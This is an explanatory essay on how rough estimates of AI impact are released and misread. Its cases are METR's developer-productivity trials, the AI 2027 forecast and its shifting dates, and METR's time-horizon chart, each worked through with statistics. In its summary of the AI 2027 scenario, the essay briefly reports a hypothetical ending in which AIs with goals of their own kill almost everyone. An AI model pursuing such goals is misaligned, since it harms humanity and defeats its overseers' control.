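# Releasing rough estimates of AI risk and impact: misreading, alarm, correction and the display of uncertainty

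## What a rough estimate is and what can go wrong when it is released

A rough estimate is a number that its authors publish while they still expect the data, method or definitions behind it to change. Research on artificial intelligence produces many such estimates, such as the year AI will match human experts, the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, the share of jobs or cyberattacks it affects, and the grade a company earns for safety. AI systems change within months, and governments and firms make decisions about them whether or not good numbers exist. Researchers therefore must choose when to publish and how much uncertainty to show with the figure. Readers may take the number as more exact than the evidence allows, which is false precision, or react to something the researchers never claimed.

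### How 19% travelled

In July 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which describes a trial with 16 experienced programmers. Each listed real tasks from a codebase they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, a result that surprised METR's own staff.

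That 19% is a point estimate, a single best-guess value. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) gives the trial's 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39%. Such an interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided the method's assumptions hold. The 19% also depends on choices in the analysis. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and correcting for this lowered the estimate. Using extreme guesses about review time for the tasks that nobody had yet reviewed changed the 19% to 14% or 23%. Becker and colleagues warn against overgeneralizing and write that AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

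The abstract gives the number of developers, their experience and the date of the tools, but omits the interval. METR's web summary was shorter. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted its conclusion: "they take 19% longer than without—AI makes them slower". The sentence before it specified experienced open-source developers working in their own repositories, but anyone who copied only the conclusion left that out. In its headline *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?*, ITPro answered that the tools are "actually slowing developers down". It put the word "experienced" in the line below and left METR's caution that this was a single snapshot in a single setting to the body of the article. A headline has room for a qualification, as Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) shows.

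METR had expected much of this. In a post on how it communicated the result, METR (2025) recalls that many readers had taken its earlier chart of the length of tasks AI can complete as a claim about all tasks, though it covered only software tasks that a program can score. This time the staff assumed that the main graph would circulate on its own. They considered the title "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which they thought was the more robust finding, but rejected it because it would have played down the slowdown they had measured. They started instead from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as they could to the title and subtitle.

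Some readers saw the qualifications and dismissed them. In the discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter accused the researchers of spinning the result as narrowly as possible and said it "generalizes pretty well". According to the statistician Ben Recht (2025), people on Twitter called the result clearly wrong, while people on Bluesky said they had told everyone so.

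In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup.

Later citations reflected little of this. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (October 2026), a study of software developers, gives the trial one sentence, which reports a 19% slowdown among developers who worked on their own code and thought that AI had made them faster, but includes no interval and no date for the tools. In *Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues wrote that METR's follow-up had left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", when it had changed from a 19% slowdown to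 an 18% reduction in time. Their table lists the first result as −19%, where the minus sign means a slowdown, and the follow-up as −18%, where METR's minus sign meant less time. METR's own phrasing probably added to the confusion, since it wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally is a slowdown. The review's abstract also describes the one trial as "independent randomised trials".

### What a confidence interval covers

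To get from task times to a percentage, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, and the interval runs from e^(β − 1.96·SE) − 1 to e^(β + 1.96·SE) − 1. SE is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate of β would vary from one sample of tasks to the next. The published range of 2% to 39% corresponds to a β of about 0.174 and a standard error of about 0.079.

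The interval covers only sampling error, the variation that comes from which tasks and coin flips happened to end up in the study. It doesn't include doubt about the assumptions or about whether the measure captures what readers care about.

Suppose a researcher could time every task twice, once with AI and once without, and found that AI adds 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between tasks. With 16 tasks, the standard error is 40/√16 = 10 points, and the interval runs from about 0% to 40%. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error is 1 point and the interval shrinks to 18% to 22%, which looks precise.

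But suppose that 16 developers did those 1,600 tasks, a hundred each, and that all the variation lies between developers, so that AI slows one by 60% on every task and speeds up another by 20% on every task. The researcher then has only 16 independent observations, and the interval for developers in general should still run from about 0% to 40%. The formula gave 18% to 22% because it treats every task as an independent observation. METR's calculation makes a similar assumption about 246 tasks by 16 people, and METR's separate estimates for each developer show a slowdown for only three quarters of them.

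Or suppose that the developers hold back half of their tasks because they refuse to do them without AI, and that AI would cut the time for those tasks by 40%. If both halves would take equally long without AI, AI saves 10% over all their work. The interval of 18% to 22% *more* time is far from that figure, and more data of the same kind would only narrow it around the wrong value.

METR's second experiment had this problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part at all, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound on the true speedup. The interval, from 38% less time to 9% more, does not account for these effects.

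Even with a perfect sample, time may be the wrong thing to measure. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey that asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they created with AI, because gains in value and speed can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. Its example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. If the dashboard takes one hour with AI instead of ten by hand, and is worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the gain is tenfold in speed but twofold in value, since the researcher would never have built it without AI. A confidence interval around the tenfold figure would not show a manager this difference.

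Some publishers separately list the doubts that their intervals leave out. The research group Epoch AI estimates how long engineers would have needed to write AI-assisted code unaided, and gives 90% intervals that treat each contributor's day as an independent observation. It notes separately that the AI judges' time estimates are noisy, and that the results overstate the real gain because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

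Many rough estimates about AI are forecasts that aren't based on a sample. Their ranges express what a forecaster believes, and the choice of central number matters a good deal. The mode is the single most likely value, while the median has half the probability on each side. If a forecaster gives some AI milestone a 30% chance of arriving next year, 15% the year after, 10% the year after that, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades, the mode is next year and the median is the third year. "Most likely next year" and "probably not next year" both describe this forecast accurately. A scenario, meaning a detailed story of one possible future, adds to the confusion because readers tend to take it as a prediction, though its authors may set it at the mode or at a date they think even less likely.

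### Four ways for a release to fail

Sometimes the number is wrong, as with the now-withdrawn claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Errors can also be introduced by people who repeat a result. METR reported the direction of its second result correctly, but Michels and colleagues reported the opposite direction.

A correct number can still mislead if people misread what it counts. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported in a headline that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce. The figure came from the Iceberg Index, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the questions and answers that accompany MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, a score of 12% for an occupation means that AI overlaps with skills worth 12% of its wage value, "not 12% of jobs", and the index does not estimate job losses. Suppose 100 people in an office each earn $50,000,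 and AI has the technical ability to supply skills worth $6,000 of each salary. The index is then 12%, but AI could not do anyone's whole job. Fortune explained further down the story that the index does not forecast layoffs. Giving a range of 10% to 14% would not have helped a reader who stopped at the headline, because that reader would still have mistaken a share of wage value for a share of workers.

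Some posts misread METR's follow-up in the optimistic direction, reporting it as a finding of an "18% productivity boost". Bowley (2026) objected to them in *METR's developer productivity research*. The posts ignored METR's own assessment of its data. They also got the arithmetic wrong, because a developer who needs 18% less time per task finishes about 22% more tasks per hour.

People can also leave out the range, so that a result that might be anywhere from 2% to 39% becomes 19%. This is easy to do because the sentence is still true without the range. Becker and colleagues left it out of their own abstract.

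The last failure appears later, when an estimate has been revised but people keep using the old value. On 24 July 2026, five months after METR's update, the Chinese portal Sina ran a story headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". METR never retracted the 19%, which remains its estimate for the tools of early 2025, but it no longer treats the figure as describing the present. The headline's present tense implies that the figure is still current.

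### Publishing now or waiting

One reason to release rough estimates early is that people have to make decisions before better evidence is available. Michels and colleagues report that Shopify required its teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked for more staff. Managers who set such rules rely on beliefs about how AI affects productivity, and in 2025 even informed beliefs were poor. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result of their study, and on average both groups expected AI to cut the time taken by nearly 40%. A rough estimate with a wide interval was a better guide than these predictions.

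Waiting may not produce a better number. By the time METR ran its second experiment, so many developers disliked working without AI that the original design had begun to fail. A team that had waited for a larger sample might have ended up with a figure for obsolete tools, or no figure at all. Publishing also lets others criticise the work. METR put the data from both experiments online, and one of the 16 developers in the first trial discussed it publicly with one of its authors. Withholding an estimate also doesn't stop other people from publishing numbers. METR makes this point about summaries, arguing that if the researchers don't write a short version, people with less context will, and may take less care.

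However, *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an incorrect message is nearly impossible to remove from the public record. It adds that people demand exact information about risks even where none exists, and that they are more suspicious of an organization that has been wrong before. That suspicion could do serious harm to a group whose warnings may matter later. Some researchers also worry about panic, meaning fear that leads people to act against their own interests. Worry, attention, price movements and quarrels on Bluesky do not count as panic by themselves. Experiments are needed to establish how often forecasts and warnings about AI cause panic.

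The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions built on fragile assumptions "incredible certitude". Manski's main example in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018) is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicts the cost of new laws ten years ahead without giving a range. Manski fears that people who learn to take such numbers at face value may end up disregarding truth altogether. This is a reason to avoid careless early release, but Manski's proposed remedy is to state the uncertainty, which does not require withholding the estimate. The same account praises the National Weather Service for a very early release that gave no number, its announcement that "all impacts are unknown" as Hurricane Harvey flooded Texas in 2017.

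The other argument for waiting is anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to the first number people see. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, reported in 2022 that developers finished a task 55% faster with it. That figure came from one two-hour exercise with 95 developers, and a later paper on the same trial gave an interval of 21% to 89%. Michels and colleagues found that it was the most-repeated productivity number in their review, although every extension to a broader population found a smaller effect; a field experiment with 4,867 developers found a 26% increase in tasks completed per week. This is a good reason for caution about early numbers, but METR's trial, the first independent randomised one in their collection, appeared almost three years after GitHub's figure. Until then, there were few independent estimates to compare with the seller's.

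## The AI 2027 forecast and its changing dates

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the story, a company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027. Its AIs then speed up their own improvement and within about a year reach superintelligence, meaning they far outdo the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AIs that have developed goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. *AI 2027* calls the story a "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures".

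### One title, several dates

The group also published a statistical model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, one version extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and estimated how long it would take to get from there to real work. The two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028.

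Eli Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own forecasts were later. Lifland, who worked on the model, thought it might be missing something and put the superhuman coder in 2030. His median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2031, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group posted in January 2026, gives both medians.

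In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story was set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. The median had moved later by publication, but shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, gave a similar explanation on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and that "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than four out of five possible futures. That description is hard to reconcile with the phrase "best guess" on the scenario's own page.

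### How the medians moved

The group's medians for AGI moved later for nine months and then earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts the roughly 1.5 years by which the group said its AGI medians had moved.

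Lifland attributes the July 2025 change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", apparently METR's finding that month that AI slowed experienced programmers down. If so, one rough estimate influenced another within weeks.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April 2026 move to METR's revised time horizons, results for new AI models, and Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to handle three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, and he cut this to one year. His median date for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

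These revisions are small compared with the earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024. Some of the older figures are reconstructions. For 2018, the group had only Kokotajlo's estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and guessed his median from that.

In August 2026 the forecasts moved slightly earlier, and their definition changed. The group's supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government limits on AI, but some authors had been assuming there would be none. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as the technology allowed. Dates based on that assumption should be earlier than dates that allow for a slowdown, so differences between forecasts made before and after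 August 2026 may reflect the new definition as well as changes in the authors' views.

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

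Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even their most aggressive model run, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%. Either something quite improbable had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model's range had been too narrow. They looked mainly for faults in the model. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

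Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence behind the revision. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 pointed out in *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026) that the public version of METR's report omits the specific evidence for one important judgment, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. The article also included the condition about a slowdown, described AI's share of the speedup as a subjective guess, and compared the new forecast with Kokotajlo's earlier one for the same milestone. Several English-language newspapers had covered the previous large revision less carefully.

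### The delay that newspapers reported

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released on 31 December 2025, put the median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the April model had, mainly because the group had improved its equations for how AI automates AI research. Little of the shift came from observing a slowdown in AI progress, although Kokotajlo also thought events were running somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario.

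The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In the Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It contrasted 2027 with the "early 2030s" for autonomous coding and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. But it also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

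In its January post, the AI Futures Project objected first that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc. had implied it was confident of 2027. Its more technical complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with an output of the new model. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

That model output, shown on the website, was the date that results from setting every parameter to its median. This is a third statistic, distinct from both the mode and the median, and it can be far from the median of all the model's results. Suppose that AGI requires two steps, and each independently takes one, two or six years with equal probability. The median for each step is two years, so the median parameters give a total of four years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years,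 and their median is seven.

The same four newspapers also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the website opened with Lifland's parameters when the stories appeared, as a note at the top left explained. The Irish Examiner's 2034 figure presumably came from those settings too. The mistake mattered because Lifland's median for AGI was then about four years later than Kokotajlo's.

The newspapers were right, though, that the forecasts had become later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, if "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes in its own graph. But a reader who compared the story's date for superintelligence, 2027, with the article's, 2034, would have seen a delay of seven years.

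### A false delay in numbers

The following invented forecast, from early 2025, shows how such a delay can appear when nobody has changed their mind.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | 8% | 9% |
| 2027 | 16% | 25% |
| 2028 | 12% | 37% |
| 2029 | 8% | 45% |
| 2030 | 6% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 71% |
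| 2036–2045 | 15% (1.5% a year) | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | n/a |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has a probability as high as 16%. The median is 2030, because the cumulative probability passes 50% late in that year. The median is later than the mode because AGI can't arrive much before 2027 but can arrive any number of years after it.

Suppose a forecaster gives the mode, 2027, in April, and a reporter asks for the median the following January. The forecaster answers 2030, and the reporter runs a headline that an expert has pushed AGI back three years, although no number in the table has changed.

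If the forecaster then actually changes their mind and moves every row one year later, the mode goes from 2027 to 2028 and the median from 2030 to 2031. Comparing mode with mode, or median with median, gives a delay of one year, while comparing the old mode with the new median gives four years.

Even a correct comparison of medians can mislead, because time passes between forecasts. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2027, the forecaster has to drop the 9% assigned to 2025 and 2026 and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.91. The median moves to the end of 2031, about a year later than before, but the chance of AGI within the next twelve months has risen from 1% to almost 18%. The headline "Expert pushes back AGI" would be accurate about the median, but it would wrongly suggest to someone worried about the coming year that AGI had become less likely in that time.

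### titotal's critique of the model

The model had faults of its own. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of it, whose main target was a curve that the authors called superexponential. AI's time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is therefore

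4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In the original model, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI starts from 15 minutes or a few nanoseconds. A superhuman coder therefore arrives by then, whether it needs a horizon of a month or a thousand years. The result depended heavily on the 10% figure, but the model included no uncertainty about it.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project defended using a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and only a curve steeper than an exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. The argument is sound, but it supports superexponential growth at some point, not this particular curve starting in 2025. The group agreed with titotal that many curves fit the past data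 and that its own reasoning had been underdeveloped. It still concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more weight than the original 45%.

The forecasters accepted other criticisms. titotal had found a bug in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, and fixing it moved the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months later. That fix, corrections to problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small improvements by the forecasters themselves moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500 under a bounty program it had advertised in advance.

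titotal also complained that the written description misrepresented parts of the code. Lifland had already put a revised model on the website on 8 June, while titotal was still working on the critique, so some of the objections applied only to the earlier version. When the same page holds different models in different months, a reader needs a version number or a dated list of changes to know which one a quoted result came from.

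The group called corrections of this size normal in a young field. That may be true, but 27 months is about as large as the whole shift in Kokotajlo's median that newspapers reported in January. The correction also shows why a model's output needs a human forecast beside it. Lifland had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 from the start because the model might be wrong in ways nobody had found yet, and the corrected model came close to that date.

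titotal went further and argued against yearly forecasts altogether, on the ground that they would "only cement overconfidence". The authors replied that people can't avoid guessing. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, who might accept a 10% chance that AGI arrives before graduation but not a much higher one. Refusing to give a number still leaves this person with a decision that depends on one. A number with a known bug would have been a poor guide too, but titotal could find the bug only because the group had published the code.

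### How far the title was to blame

Readers understandably thought the group was predicting 2027, because the year is in the title and the story is vivid and full of exact dates. titotal thought the forecast spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. The authors reply that they stated their uncertainty several times in the original text and were never confident of any particular year.

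Both are right, but the group's defence covers only part of what went wrong. General statements of uncertainty should have stopped newspapers from implying that the group was sure of 2027. But a reporter who wanted to know how much the forecast had changed needed the old median, which those statements did not provide. The group conceded in January that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median of 2028 at launch, but in a separate blog post.

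The second ending also did not show how uncertain the dates were. Lifland told AXRP that the team included it partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. It does show uncertainty about whether humanity survives, but the story branches only after OpenBrain has automated most of its research, so superhuman AI arrives at around the same time in both endings. A second version in which it arrives in 2032 would have shown the uncertainty that the newspapers missed, but it would have required the rewriting that the team wanted to avoid.

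The reporters still made avoidable mistakes. The website named the person whose parameters it used, and Kokotajlo had publicly corrected the 2027 baseline in November. A different title would probably have prevented the misunderstanding about 2027, but not the confusion between Lifland's settings and Kokotajlo's views.

### What the group changed

The first remedy came on 22 November 2025, when the authors added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer". It did not prevent the newspapers' mistakes in January. The reporters may never have reopened the scenario, but the paragraph's text also gave no years for the medians. It would have been more useful, and hardly longer, to say that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031.

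After the stories appeared, the group changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's parameters. Reporters usually attribute the forecast to Kokotajlo, so the dates they take from the page will now match the name they give. But the page still opens with only one person's parameters, so anyone who quotes it as the group's view will leave out Lifland's later dates. Showing both names and both dates side by side would prevent that error too.

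The table of past forecasts is the best of the remedies. It lists mode, median and model output separately for each milestone, and a longer log gives each author's AGI median over the years, often with the original quotation, so anyone can compare forecasts of the same kind. The log isn't perfectly consistent, since Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 concerns a "point of no return" and one from 2023 concerns the automation of remote jobs, neither of which is quite AGI. The table's main weakness was that the group published it on 27 January, after the stories. If the group had published it with the new model on 31 December, reporters would have had the right baseline for their stories.

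The AI Futures Project has also updated its forecasts often, in April, August and November 2026, though it missed its tentative quarterly schedule. The April post appeared under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Frequent revisions make any single one harder to present as a retreat. Between these updates, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story with events, a check that a new median does not provide. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

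However, the November update's headline repeated the problem with the original title. It was that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", softened only by "Looks Like", and the condition about a slowdown appeared only in the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the probability of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

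Another proposal is to publish a broad range of dates instead of a single year. In the invented forecast above, the middle 80% of the probability runs from early 2027 to after 2045. Readers would not mistake this range for a prediction of 2027, and moving the whole forecast by a year would barely change the headline. But the range is nearly useless to Lifland's prospective law student, who needs to know how likely AGI is in the next few years. Two forecasters could both publish "2027 to after 2045" even if one gave a 12% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and the other gave 25%. A better release would also give the chance of arrival by a few fixed dates, such as 25% by the end of 2027 and 51% by the end of 2030, and use the same dates in each update.

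Readers can still drop a range when they summarize a forecast. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly, quoted the group's 35–65% correctly. His next sentence summarized it as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", although the lower end of that range makes arrival by then less likely than not.

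## METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete

The AI Futures Project built one version of its April 2025 model on a chart METR published the month before. The chart compares successive AI models by their 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how long humans take to do tasks that an AI completes half of the time, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

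METR adds new models to the chart as they come out, and the chart has spread far beyond readers of the paper. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on AI's capabilities and risks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through METR's work.

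### From test results to hours

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and sets each task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. If nobody finished a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

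AI models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The formula also means that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, which is easier to work with by hand. Suppose an AI gets these results:

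| Human time for the task | Share solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by three, so all four results lie on a single curve with 4^β = 3, which makes β about 0.79. The curve crosses 50% at four hours. For an 80% success rate the odds must be 4 to 1, and the formula gives

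h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 4 hours × 0.174 ≈ 42 minutes.

Real results are never this tidy, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones.

METR calculates a 95% interval by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to get a new horizon. After many draws, it cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the horizons. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. The calculation treats the human times as exact.

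The last step is to plot log h against each model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### Wider intervals as the hard tasks ran out

For earlier models, the interval ran from roughly half the estimate to double it. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is more than three times as wide in hours, but the ratio of top to bottom matters more on a logarithmic chart. That ratio was about 4 for the earlier models, about 11 for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, so most of the loss of precision had occurred by Opus 4.5.

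Suppose a smaller suite has eight one-hour tasks and eight four-hour tasks, and an AI solves six of the first and four of the second. Its horizon is four hours, the length at which it solves half the tasks. If it solved one fewer four-hour task, the fitted horizon would be 2.6 hours, and if it solved one more, the horizon would be 13 hours. In the 13-hour case, the AI solves more than half of the longest tasks, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length beyond any that were tested. This is why the upper end of METR's intervals is so much further from the estimate than the lower end.

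Opus 4.6 was nearly in this position. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, none of them longer than 30. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but still concluded from the result that the forecast was plainly too low, since Opus 4.6 could already solve most of the long tasks with ten months left in the year.

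METR also tried other ways of analysing the same results, and most of them lowered the figure for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Correcting for noise and leaving out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

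The second row is correct, even though better results on easy tasks give a *shorter* horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at trivial tasks, and under the formula such failures are almost impossible unless the curve is fairly flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so these failures lengthen the 50% horizon. It also falls below 80% sooner, so the standard fit gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

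METR bases its noise correction on tasks that several people completed. It estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are less accurate. The largest values in noisy data tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than their labels. METR warns against relying on the corrected figures because the correction is itself very uncertain. Even the lowest value in the table is just inside the published interval.

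The chart also had one outright error, a term in the fitting procedure that made all the curves too flat. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR recorded the correction, dated 3 March 2026, in a log on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May it added a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Anyone who finds an old value quoted can use the log to see why it differs from the current one.

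### What people read into it

LessWrong users argued about whether the result for Opus 4.5 meant anything. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter repeated the interval, from under two hours to over 20, and said there was too little data to draw reliable conclusions. Another doubted the logistic curve. Someone replied that many other curves fit the success rates and still produce exponential growth across models. They were mostly discussing different things, since the first complaint was about one model's value and the reply was about the trend.

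According to Transformer, people endlessly posted screenshots of the chart on X, often to suggest that AI might soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Days after METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the dial "from feverish to panicked". This describes a mood among people who follow AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted against their own interests.

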